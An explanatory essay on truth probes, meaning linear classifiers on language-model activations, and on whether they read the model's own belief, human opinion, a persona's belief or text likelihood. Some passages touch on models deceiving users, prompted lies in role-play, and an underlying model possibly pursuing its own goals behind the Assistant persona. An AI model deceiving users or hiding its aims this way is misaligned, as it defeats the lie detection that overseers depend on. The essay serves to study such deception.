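# Whose Belief Truth Probes Find in Language Models: the Model's, Humans' or a Character's

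## What does a truth probe measure, and whose belief could it be?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and estimates whether the sentence is true. A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers build truth probes because a model's written answers are an unreliable guide to the information inside it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that a model may repeat a common misconception, or deceive its user, even though it encodes better information. If probes proved reliable on questions that people can check, researchers might then use them on questions that people cannot check, which is the aim of research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

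For most test sentences, the truth is also what most people believe and usually what they write. This makes it hard to tell a probe that detects truth from one that detects public opinion.

### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then updates each token's list in turn, using the lists of the tokens before it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain why probes usually use the activation at the end of the sentence. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The earth is round" the activation for "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the activation for "round" can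 represent the whole sentence as true or false.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, a sentence produces an activation of three numbers, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (1, −2, 0) and bias b = −0.2. The weighted sum plus b is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.0, and the sigmoid of 2.0 is about 0.88. Researchers read this output as "probably true". The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

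To train the probe, a researcher collects statements, labels each one true (1) or false (0), runs them through the model and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single statement is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0. In the example above, the loss is 0.13 if the statement is labelled true and 2.13 if it is labelled false, so the loss is large when the probe confidently disagrees with the label. The language model does not change during training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical setup, with activations taken from the final token, 70 per cent of each dataset used for training and 30 per cent held back for testing. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also find w without an optimiser, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from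 that of the true ones. On larger models, this direction classifies about as well as a trained one.

Two numbers summarise how well a probe does. Accuracy is the share of test statements for which the output falls on the correct side of a cut-off, normally 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two can differ. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false statement 0.7 has an AUROC of 1, but its accuracy on a balanced test is 50 per cent because every score is above the cut-off. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a similar effect, in which the formatting of a chat shifts a probe's scores as a whole, so it compares groups of statements instead of relying on raw scores.

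By these measures, truth probes do well on simple material. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 work in which Bürger and colleagues reached 94 per cent accuracy on unambiguous truths and falsehoods, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers across the models and datasets in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026). The activations therefore contain something that lets a linear boundary separate true sentences from false ones, but it is still unclear what that is.

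### The candidates

A truth probe reads a model's activations and has no access to the world, so it can return the right answer only where the model has computed something that bears on it. Even then, the right answer may not be what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle has a record of being wrong about stock prices. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, so the uncle believes none of them. Training a probe can likewise find a way to turn information in the activations into correct labels, even if the model never uses the information that way.

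Model belief means what a model treats as true when it predicts or reasons, though whether models have beliefs is disputed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that neither accuracy nor coherence (roughly, obeying logic and probability) is enough on its own to make an internal representation a belief. Its other two standards are use (the model relies on the representation) and uniformity (the same representation serves across subjects). Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria to probes on large models. They found strong accuracy and moderate coherence, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. They count this as support for belief on some philosophical accounts.

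A more modest approach is to define belief by behaviour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses "default belief" for the stance that a model's ordinary helpful-assistant character takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks consistency by sampling five answers to each question. The researchers then discard every question the assistant gets wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether probes recover the assistant's stance while the model plays someone else. But default belief and fact agree on every remaining question, so the test cannot show which of the two a probe tracks.

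A truth probe could also measure predicted human belief, which is the model's representation of what people, or one particular person, would say is true. There is direct evidence that some models have such representations. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, short stories in which a character may miss an event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. If Noor does not see the swap, "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false in the story, but Noor believes it. The researchers trained one set of linear probes on the facts of each story and another on the character's view, using the activations of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads predicted the facts accurately.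 For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers passed 80 per cent accuracy.

In practice, the person whose view matters most is often the user. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) added mistaken opinions to questions, such as a remark that the capital of France is probably London, and the models made more errors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) finds that models also revise their answers on claims attributed to other sources, and that the internal components involved overlap. So if a probe's score rises after a user's claim, the probe might be picking up the user's opinion, but the model could also have revised its own estimate without keeping a separate record of what the user thinks.

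Persona belief is what a character played or described by the model believes to be true. Sturgeon and colleagues built test statements for it by asking which false claims a historical figure would have accepted. One such claim for Charles Darwin in 1882 is that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists then thought filled space. Darwin is an obvious persona, but the helpful assistant is also a character, so persona belief is less distinct from the "default belief" described above than it first appears.

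The simplest alternative to a belief is that a truth probe measures how likely a sentence is as text. For sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability that Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. With "not" inserted, the correlation became −0.63, because the model still rated "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". As a check, they trained probes only to tell likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth diverge, so likelihood cannot be all that truth probes measure. Sturgeon and colleagues nonetheless acknowledge that their own probes may track likelihood or coherence.

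A truth probe may also measure which answer the situation calls for. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on right and wrong answers to basic science questions in Gemma 3, a Google model. They then opened the conversation by announcing "opposite day" and giving two reversed answers as examples. On new questions, the probe now scored wrong answers higher than right ones. They suspected that the probe had tracked whichever behaviour counted as correct, which matches the facts only because chat models learn in training to answer factually.

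The table compares seven statements across the main candidates for what a truth probe measures. It assumes a hypothetical capable model and the persona of Darwin in 1882. The entries are illustrative judgements.

| Statement | Fact | Model belief | Predicted human belief | Persona belief | Likely as text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | True | True | True | Yes |
| Paris is not in France. | False | False | False | False | Last word likely |
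| Humans have exactly five senses. | False | False | Mostly true | True | Yes |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | False | False | Mostly no view | True | In old books |
| Scandium has the atomic number 21. | True | True | Mostly no view | No view | Yes |
| The capital of France is London (the user has just said so). | False | False | People: false; this user: true | False | More so after the remark |
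| Last night's match ended in a draw (it did). | True | No view | True for those who watched | No view | Middling |

The columns match for the Paris sentence, and many of the datasets that researchers use to train and test probes are filled with sentences like it. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements to be sure that the models had learned the answers. Such statements are useful for showing that some truth-like feature exists, but they are poorly suited to finding out which one it is.

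### A worked example with 1,000 statements

In an invented example, a test set has 500 true and 500 false statements. Of the false ones, 40 are misconceptions that most people accept, and most people are right about the other 960 statements. One probe matches majority opinion on every statement. Another tracks the truth but is wrong on a random 5 per cent of statements.

| | Human-opinion probe | Noisy truth probe |
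|---|---|---|
| 960 ordinary statements | 960 correct (100%) | 912 correct (95%) |
| 40 misconceptions | 0 correct (0%) | 38 correct (95%) |
| All 1,000 | 960 correct (96%) | 950 correct (95%) |

The human-opinion probe measures the wrong thing but scores 96 per cent, against 95 for the truth probe, which would need an error rate below 4 per cent to beat it. The one-point gap is also close to noise, since a fresh draw of 1,000 statements would typically move either score by 0.6 or 0.7 of a point. The human-opinion probe also has the higher AUROC. If the probes output only 1 or 0, it ranks a random true statement above a random false one 92 per cent of the time and ties them the other 8 per cent. Counting ties as half gives 0.96, against 0.95 for the truth probe. Removing the misconceptions to clean the dataset makes the problem worse, because the human-opinion probe then scores 100 per cent.

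The human-opinion probe gets none of the 40 misconceptions right, while the other probe gets 38. Scores on these misconceptions are harder to interpret when the aim is to measure the model's own belief. Suppose the model shares 10 of the 40 misconceptions and is right about everything else. A probe that reads the model's belief with a 3 per cent error rate would then score about 96.1 per cent overall, almost the same as the human-opinion probe, and would get only about 29 of the 40 right. Errors on misconceptions therefore do not by themselves show that a probe reads public opinion. The tester also has to know which misconceptions the model holds.

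When several features agree on nearly all the statements in a test, a high score does not determine which of them the probe reads. This is the identification problem. Farquhar and colleagues use "identification issues" for one case of it, the difficulty of telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, and they expect this difficulty to persist in methods that use no labels, such as contrast-consistent search. Adding more test statements of the same kind does not help, because every candidate would still score as well. Only statements on which two candidates disagree can tell those two apart, and different pairs need different statements. For example, misconceptions distinguish public opinion from fact, and the aether sentence distinguishes Darwin's beliefs from those of nearly everyone alive.

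In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b that reached 82.6 per cent accuracy on scientific facts, a subject absent from the training data. When they tested such probes on negated versions of the facts, accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent, below chance. The probes had found a feature that matched truth in plain sentences but not in sentences containing "not". Negation is easy to add to a dataset, and Marks and Tegmark did so, but they still wrote that their statements could not separate truth from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann expect some of this ambiguity to remain however carefully people choose the data, because a labelled dataset can only contain statements that people can label.

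## Why would a language model represent several kinds of belief, and is one of them its own?

Language models learn to predict both accurate texts and texts that repeat mistakes, generally without labels to distinguish them. There is a good argument that this training would still produce a representation of truth, although this is not obvious. The same argument implies that models should also represent what particular writers and characters believe.

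### Why predicting text rewards tracking truth

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, made the argument in two claims. Suppose a prompt lists several very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, and the model has the information to work out such answers. Burns first claims that a good predictor will answer further questions correctly, because a text that has been right so far will probably be right again. He then claims that the model will therefore learn to represent whether a text is true. The model can infer how truthful the writer is, and this helps it predict the words that follow, much as recognising a hostile tone helps it predict the rest of a film review.

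In an invented example, half of all quiz transcripts come from experts, who answer 95 per cent of questions correctly, and half come from guessers, who answer 50 per cent correctly. Before the model has seen any answers, its best forecast is a 72.5 per cent chance that the next one is correct. After three correct answers, the chance that the writer is an expert rises to about 87 per cent and the forecast rises to about 89 per cent. If the first three answers are wrong instead, the forecast drops to about 50 per cent. To make these adjustments, the model has to compare the answers in the text with answers it can work out itself.

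This shows that the information is useful, but the model might not store it in a form that a linear probe can read. It could use what it has learned to choose the next word without ever computing a separate "true" or "false" for the sentence before. On questions that people can answer, "what a well-informed writer would say" also predicts text as well as truth does. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in the models of his time roughly represented what a human would say is true.

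In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) work out a version of the argument in a model small enough to analyse. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

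They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was factual. About 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with a probability of 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. This is weaker support than it looks, because in this kind of labelling an event counts as false when the article presents it as not having happened, as in "the talks did not take place", so an article with many false events can be entirely accurate.

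The main evidence comes from synthetic data. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and both are random otherwise.

Suppose a model has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first pair was correct. It has to hedge on the second attribute, giving the correct one a probability of about ρ and spreading the other 1 − ρ thinly over the alternatives. A model that checks the first pair can commit to the correct attribute after a match and spread its probability evenly after a mismatch. When there are many possible attributes, the average reduction in loss, measured in bits, is

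H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Checking the first pair saves the model, on each prediction, a number of bits equal to the entropy of the hidden true-or-false variable. If half of the examples are false, it saves one bit. If only 1 per cent are false, it saves about 0.08 bits, so the model still has some incentive to track truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on data in which 1 per cent of examples were false. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but it then still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model became less confident after a false pair.

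The model compares each subject with the attribute that follows it. An attention head averages the representations of the two, and training shapes these representations so that a subject and its correct attribute largely cancel out. A mismatched pair leaves a bigger remainder. The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length, a step called normalisation. After a match, the activation is short, so rescaling amplifies the model's prediction for the next attribute. After a mismatch, the remainder takes up much of the fixed length, so the prediction is weaker. A linear probe can distinguish matches from mismatches only after the rescaling.

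In this experiment, the model's only standard for "true" is whether an attribute matches the one the training data usually give for that subject. If most of the training text gave a subject the wrong attribute, the same mechanism would represent the mistake as true and the correction as false, so a probe would find the majority view of the training text. Larger models might do better, since they can check one claim against others. Ravfogel and colleagues note that real text has logical dependencies that their data lack, such as that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C.

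Ravfogel and colleagues also tested some of their predictions on Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then computed the average activation for true sentences and for false ones, and added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct word more likely, even after false sentences. The result fits the hypothesis, though they consider it unlikely that large models use exactly the same mechanism as their toy model.

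### Inferring truthfulness from the kind of speaker

A model might also judge reliability by who seems to be speaking. Internet text comes from many sources, such as health agencies, newspapers and conspiracy sites. No source is right about everything, but the more reliable ones may share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group the more reliable sources into a "truthful persona", recognise it from context and produce text to match. A persona in this sense is a type of writer, which is broader than a character such as Darwin.

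Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chat-style model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Alpaca answered each question and an automated judge marked whether the answer was truthful. A linear probe then tried to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the question, before Alpaca began to answer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, peaked at about 65 per cent, which is better than chance but modest. The activations could not contain the truth value of an answer that did not yet exist, so Joshi and colleagues think the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

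The researchers then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Similar amounts of training on ordinary question-and-answer data did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and Alpaca may have learned that pattern. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful training still lowered it, to 31 per cent.

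In their most controlled test, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic from simulated speakers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For instance, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5, by addition, and incorrectly give 1, by subtraction. Some speakers mostly used the true meanings, and others mostly used the false ones. To find out whether the model could work out both answers or only the one that suited the current speaker, the researchers trained one probe to read the true answer and another to read the false one from the activation at the equals sign. They tested both probes on an operator that the model had never seen those speakers use.

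Across four speakers, the true-answer probe was 92 to 100 per cent accurate and the false-answer probe was 79 to 96 per cent accurate. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were at most 48 per cent accurate. The model apparently computed both answers for every speaker, then selected the one that fit.

This is a concrete reason to expect several truth-like features in one model. A model that has to imitate both reliable and unreliable writers benefits from representing the true and false answers at once, and a probe can find either one, depending on its training labels. The experiment made this easy, though, because a dedicated token identified each speaker and the true and false answers were equally simple to compute, neither of which is the case in ordinary text.

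### Tracking the beliefs of characters

Stories require a model to separate facts from characters' beliefs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, completed before it was trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue this story plausibly, a model has to keep track of both what Linda believes and what David is really doing.

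Zhu and colleagues ran an early test of whether models store such views separately. Their stories, including the one above about Noor and the swapped milk, came from BigToM, a benchmark for reasoning about other people's beliefs. They called the label for the facts of a story "oracle" and the label for the main character's view "protagonist".

Besides a separate probe for each label, they trained a single probe on Mistral-7B to predict which of the four combinations of labels applied. It worked reasonably well on some attention heads in the middle layers, so each of those heads carried information about both views.

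To see whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and added a chosen direction to their activations while the model answered two-option questions about what the character believed. The table shows how often Mistral-7B answered correctly when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and how often it got both versions of a story right.

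| Direction added to the activations | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "it is true in the story" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The unaltered model did worse on the false-belief questions than guessing, which would score 0.5. It usually answered as if the character knew what had really happened. Pushing along the protagonist direction alone did not help, possibly because the signal for the facts was stronger. The direction from the four-way probe doubled the false-belief score but somewhat lowered the score on true beliefs.

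The same method gave less convincing results on DeepSeek-7B. The false-belief score rose from 0.47 to 0.74, but the true-belief score fell from 0.73 to 0.63, and the share of stories where the model answered both versions correctly barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. The intervention seems to have made the model choose mismatched beliefs more often without improving its ability to tell when they applied. The Mistral result is stronger evidence that the model uses these representations, and the direction also raised Mistral's false-belief scores on two related tasks. Both models were small for their time, and GPT-4 scored 0.98 on the same false-belief questions without any intervention.

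Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle probe as reading the model's own belief. This goes further than their data, because the oracle label records only what happened in the story. Noor and her milk pitcher are fictional, and a reader can follow the plot without believing it happened. The experiment shows that a model can separate two perspectives within a text, but not that either is the model's own.

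### Is one of these beliefs the model's own?

One answer is that a language model has no beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* quotes Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not "really" know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If this is right, a truth probe finds patterns of text that happen to accompany true sentences. Its accuracy should then depend on wording and topic, and it should fail when those patterns change, as probes did when Levinstein and Herrmann added negation.

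The same two philosophers reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this argument confuses a system's goal with the way it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues supports the reply. It was trained only to predict tokens, but it learned to distinguish true pairs from false ones and used the distinction to adjust its predictions. A failed probe may also mean only that the researchers found the wrong feature. None of this shows that large models have beliefs, but it weakens the claim that sequence prediction rules them out.

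Another view is that the beliefs belong to a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) was an early statement of the idea that a chatbot is a role the underlying model plays. Marks and colleagues cite it among the sources of their persona selection model. On their account, a model learns from its original training text to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train it further on conversations, which refines one persona, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues warn against attributing beliefs to the underlying model, but consider it as sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs as about Linda's.

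Marks and colleagues' evidence includes models' reuse of internal features from their original training. For example, one feature becomes active when people in ordinary text flatter someone, and injecting it into the activations makes the Assistant flatter users. Marks and colleagues add that features from the original training may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

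If the persona selection model is right, a truth probe trained on ordinary chat should find the Assistant's beliefs, and its readings should change when the model takes on another role. A probe could also find information that the model has and the character lacks. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. If the author knows better and wants the character to be wrong, the activations should contain both the fact and the character's mistake. If the author believes it too, there is no correct belief for a probe to find.

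Marks and colleagues report a similar puzzle with Claude Haiku 4.5. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model's reasoning confirmed that it was correct, but its reply first called the sum incorrect and then reversed itself. They suspect that the model was combining two traits of the Assistant, a habit of saying "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and a reputation for being knowledgeable. A probe that tracks what the Assistant is currently asserting should change its output when the reply reverses, while one that tracks the model's arithmetic should stay the same.

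Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals of its own. The underlying model could be an agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In that case, a probe that reads the Assistant's beliefs would miss the ones that matter most for safety, and there should be another truth-like feature that keeps the same value whatever role the model plays. At the other extreme, the model could work like a simulation engine with no purposes of its own. It would still need stable information about the world to write convincing characters, so a probe could find a fixed truth-like feature in this case too. To show that the model has its own goals, researchers would therefore also have to show that it relies on the feature for ends that no character accounts for.

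*The Persona Selection Model* draws on *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which identifies a linear direction in the activations associated with the Assistant, the model's default character. The Assistant sits at one extreme of this axis, close to helpful, professional human types, and pushing the activations toward the other end can make a model seem to forget that it is an AI. The same axis exists in models not yet trained as assistants, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. The model's position on the axis is "somewhat fragile", since deliberate prompting and some natural conversations, such as emotional ones, can move it away from the Assistant end.

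If truth probes mostly read the Assistant's beliefs, their readings should become less reliable as the model moves away from the Assistant along this axis, even if nobody has asked it to play a role. Researchers could test this by recording the model's position on the axis alongside each probe score. But the axis is not a truth direction. A model could drift far from the Assistant and still give the same answers to factual questions, because most characters agree that Paris is in France.

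*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* asks what an internal representation must do to count as a belief, leaving aside whose belief it is. Researchers can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets that pay most if the person reports their true confidence, but a language model cannot receive the money. However, researchers can inspect and change a model's activations in ways that they cannot with a brain, so the paper looks for belief inside the model. A representation can meet each of the paper's four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) to varying degrees.

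The accuracy requirement applies only to questions on which the model should have true beliefs. A test therefore cannot include disputed claims, such as whether humans have free will, although researchers would most like to know a model's view on those. To be coherent, a probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" must also work on the two joined by "and", and it must give the same reading when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity fails if true sentences about cities lie at one end of a direction and true sentences about numbers lie at the other, even if a separate probe for each subject would be accurate.

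If a model has beliefs in this sense, a single probe should work across subjects and logical combinations, and changing the representation it reads should change the model's answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* allows that no such representation may exist. Mendozza and Søgaard's findings, described above, suggest that large models meet several of these requirements fairly well.

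Even a probe that meets all four requirements may not be detecting the model's own beliefs. The Assistant is well informed and mostly consistent, it discusses every subject, and its views shape what the model writes. A representation of the Assistant's beliefs could therefore meet every requirement while the model is playing the Assistant. The requirements can rule out features that do not behave like beliefs, such as one that reverses when "not" appears. To show that a belief belongs to the model as well as to the character, researchers would need to find a representation that the model still relies on when it plays a character who disagrees.

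## What do probes trained on human labels pick up when truth and human opinion differ?

A supervised truth probe learns to predict its training labels, which record what the labellers believe. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties other than truth that would match such labels almost perfectly, including "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". People can label a statement only if they have a view on it, so a probe that picks up the model's prediction of what people believe would fit the labels about as well as one that picks up truth.

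Where a human label is wrong, a probe that tracks human opinion fits it better than one that tracks the truth. A widely used set of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not clearly true. Suppose its label is "true". A probe that tracks the facts and gives the statement a score of 0.03 has a cross-entropy loss of 3.5, while a probe that tracks public opinion and gives it 0.97 has a loss of 0.03. This one statement adds as much to the first probe's loss as about 115 statements that it gets right with the same confidence, so training pushes the probe towards public opinion.

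### Early probes and the word "not"

The five-senses claim comes from a dataset in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), which has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they wrote a true sentence from one row of a reliable table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one with a value from another row. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for facts "well known to humans" and then for the opposite of each. Two annotators checked these statements, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one of them questioned. The remaining scientific facts were therefore well known and had labels both annotators accepted, so truth and public opinion differ on very few of them.

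Azaria and Mitchell ran the statements through a model, trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. The best layer of OPT-6.7b gave an average accuracy of 71 per cent. The best layer of LLaMA2-7b gave 83 per cent, with 92 per cent on cities and 69 per cent on chemical elements. A classifier of the same design reached only 54 per cent on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences gave little indication of whether they were true.

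The probe did worse on 245 statements written by OPT-6.7b. It classified about 70 per cent of them as true, although human judges accepted only 48.6 per cent, and its accuracy ranged from 56 to 64 per cent depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was classifying any sentence that seemed plausible as true. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 improved the best accuracy to 71 per cent. The higher cut-off reduces the number of statements wrongly classified as true, but it would also help a probe that ranks sentences by plausibility.

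Levinstein and Herrmann's replication on LLaMA 30b, described above, is much stronger evidence of a problem. They tested probes from three late layers on negated scientific facts and negated claims about companies, and accuracy was below 50 per cent in five of the six tests. They then added the un-negated versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 53 to 60 per cent.

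### Truth or likely text?

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may well have detected how likely the text is, because "Paris" and "France" go together with or without "not". Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to expose this kind of feature. Each dataset uses a fixed template, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and they added negated versions and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

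Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked for the activations that the model uses to judge a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with Toronto in place of Chicago, saved its activations, and copied them one at a time into the original run. If a copied activation moves the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the model uses information at that position. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and they trained their probes there.

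In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets share no subject or sentence template, so the probes cannot have relied on vocabulary from their training topic.

For the likelihood control described above, Marks and Tegmark used 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely word according to a LLaMA model. Probes trained on this text were accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, but failed on some datasets where the two diverge.

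Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the model uses the directions that their probes found. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over a set of statements. The effect is

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements before)

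If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises D for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.0 / 1.4, or about 0.71. An effect of 1 would mean that the model now treats false statements as it treats true ones. The researchers also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements. The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-13B on Spanish translations.

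| Training statements | How they found the direction | False towards true | True towards false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
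| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods produce probes with very similar accuracy on these translations, but their directions affect the model very differently. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses what a probe detects. The last row also complicates the likelihood control, since a direction that classifies facts badly still changed the model's answers substantially, perhaps because likelihood and truth are closely correlated on this dataset. Marks and Tegmark list this effect among the results they could not explain.

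The interventions do not help separate truth from public opinion, because if the model had a feature for "people would say this is true", increasing it should also make the model answer "TRUE".

### A direction that survives negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on plain statements fail on negated ones. They modelled the activation for a statement as

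activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

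The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). So t_P amounts to a signal that Paris and France are associated, whether the sentence affirms or denies the link. Marks and Tegmark had suspected such a feature and called it "close association".

In plain statements p is always +1, so a probe that uses the difference between the true and false averages has the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the gap between true and false along this direction is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 1.2, the gap is proportional to 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones on average. This would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance scores.

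Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from plain and negated statements together. In Llama-3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Their classifier, which uses t_G and adjusts its cut-off for negation, was 93.9 per cent accurate on topics absent from its training data. Logistic regression on the same data reached 94.6 per cent. The t_G direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports similar transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, though probes did better with "and" than with "or".

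The two classifiers tied on ordinary facts but differed on lies. Bürger and colleagues put the chat version of Llama-3-8B in 26 role-playing situations, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites tells a buyer that he knows of no bugs. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their classifier was 94 per cent accurate and logistic regression was 79 per cent accurate.

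The buyer would probably believe the agent, so a probe that tracked the buyer's belief would rate the lie as true. The 94 per cent result counts against the classifier working this way. But anyone who had read the whole prompt would know about the termites, so the classifier could still be tracking what a well-informed person would think.

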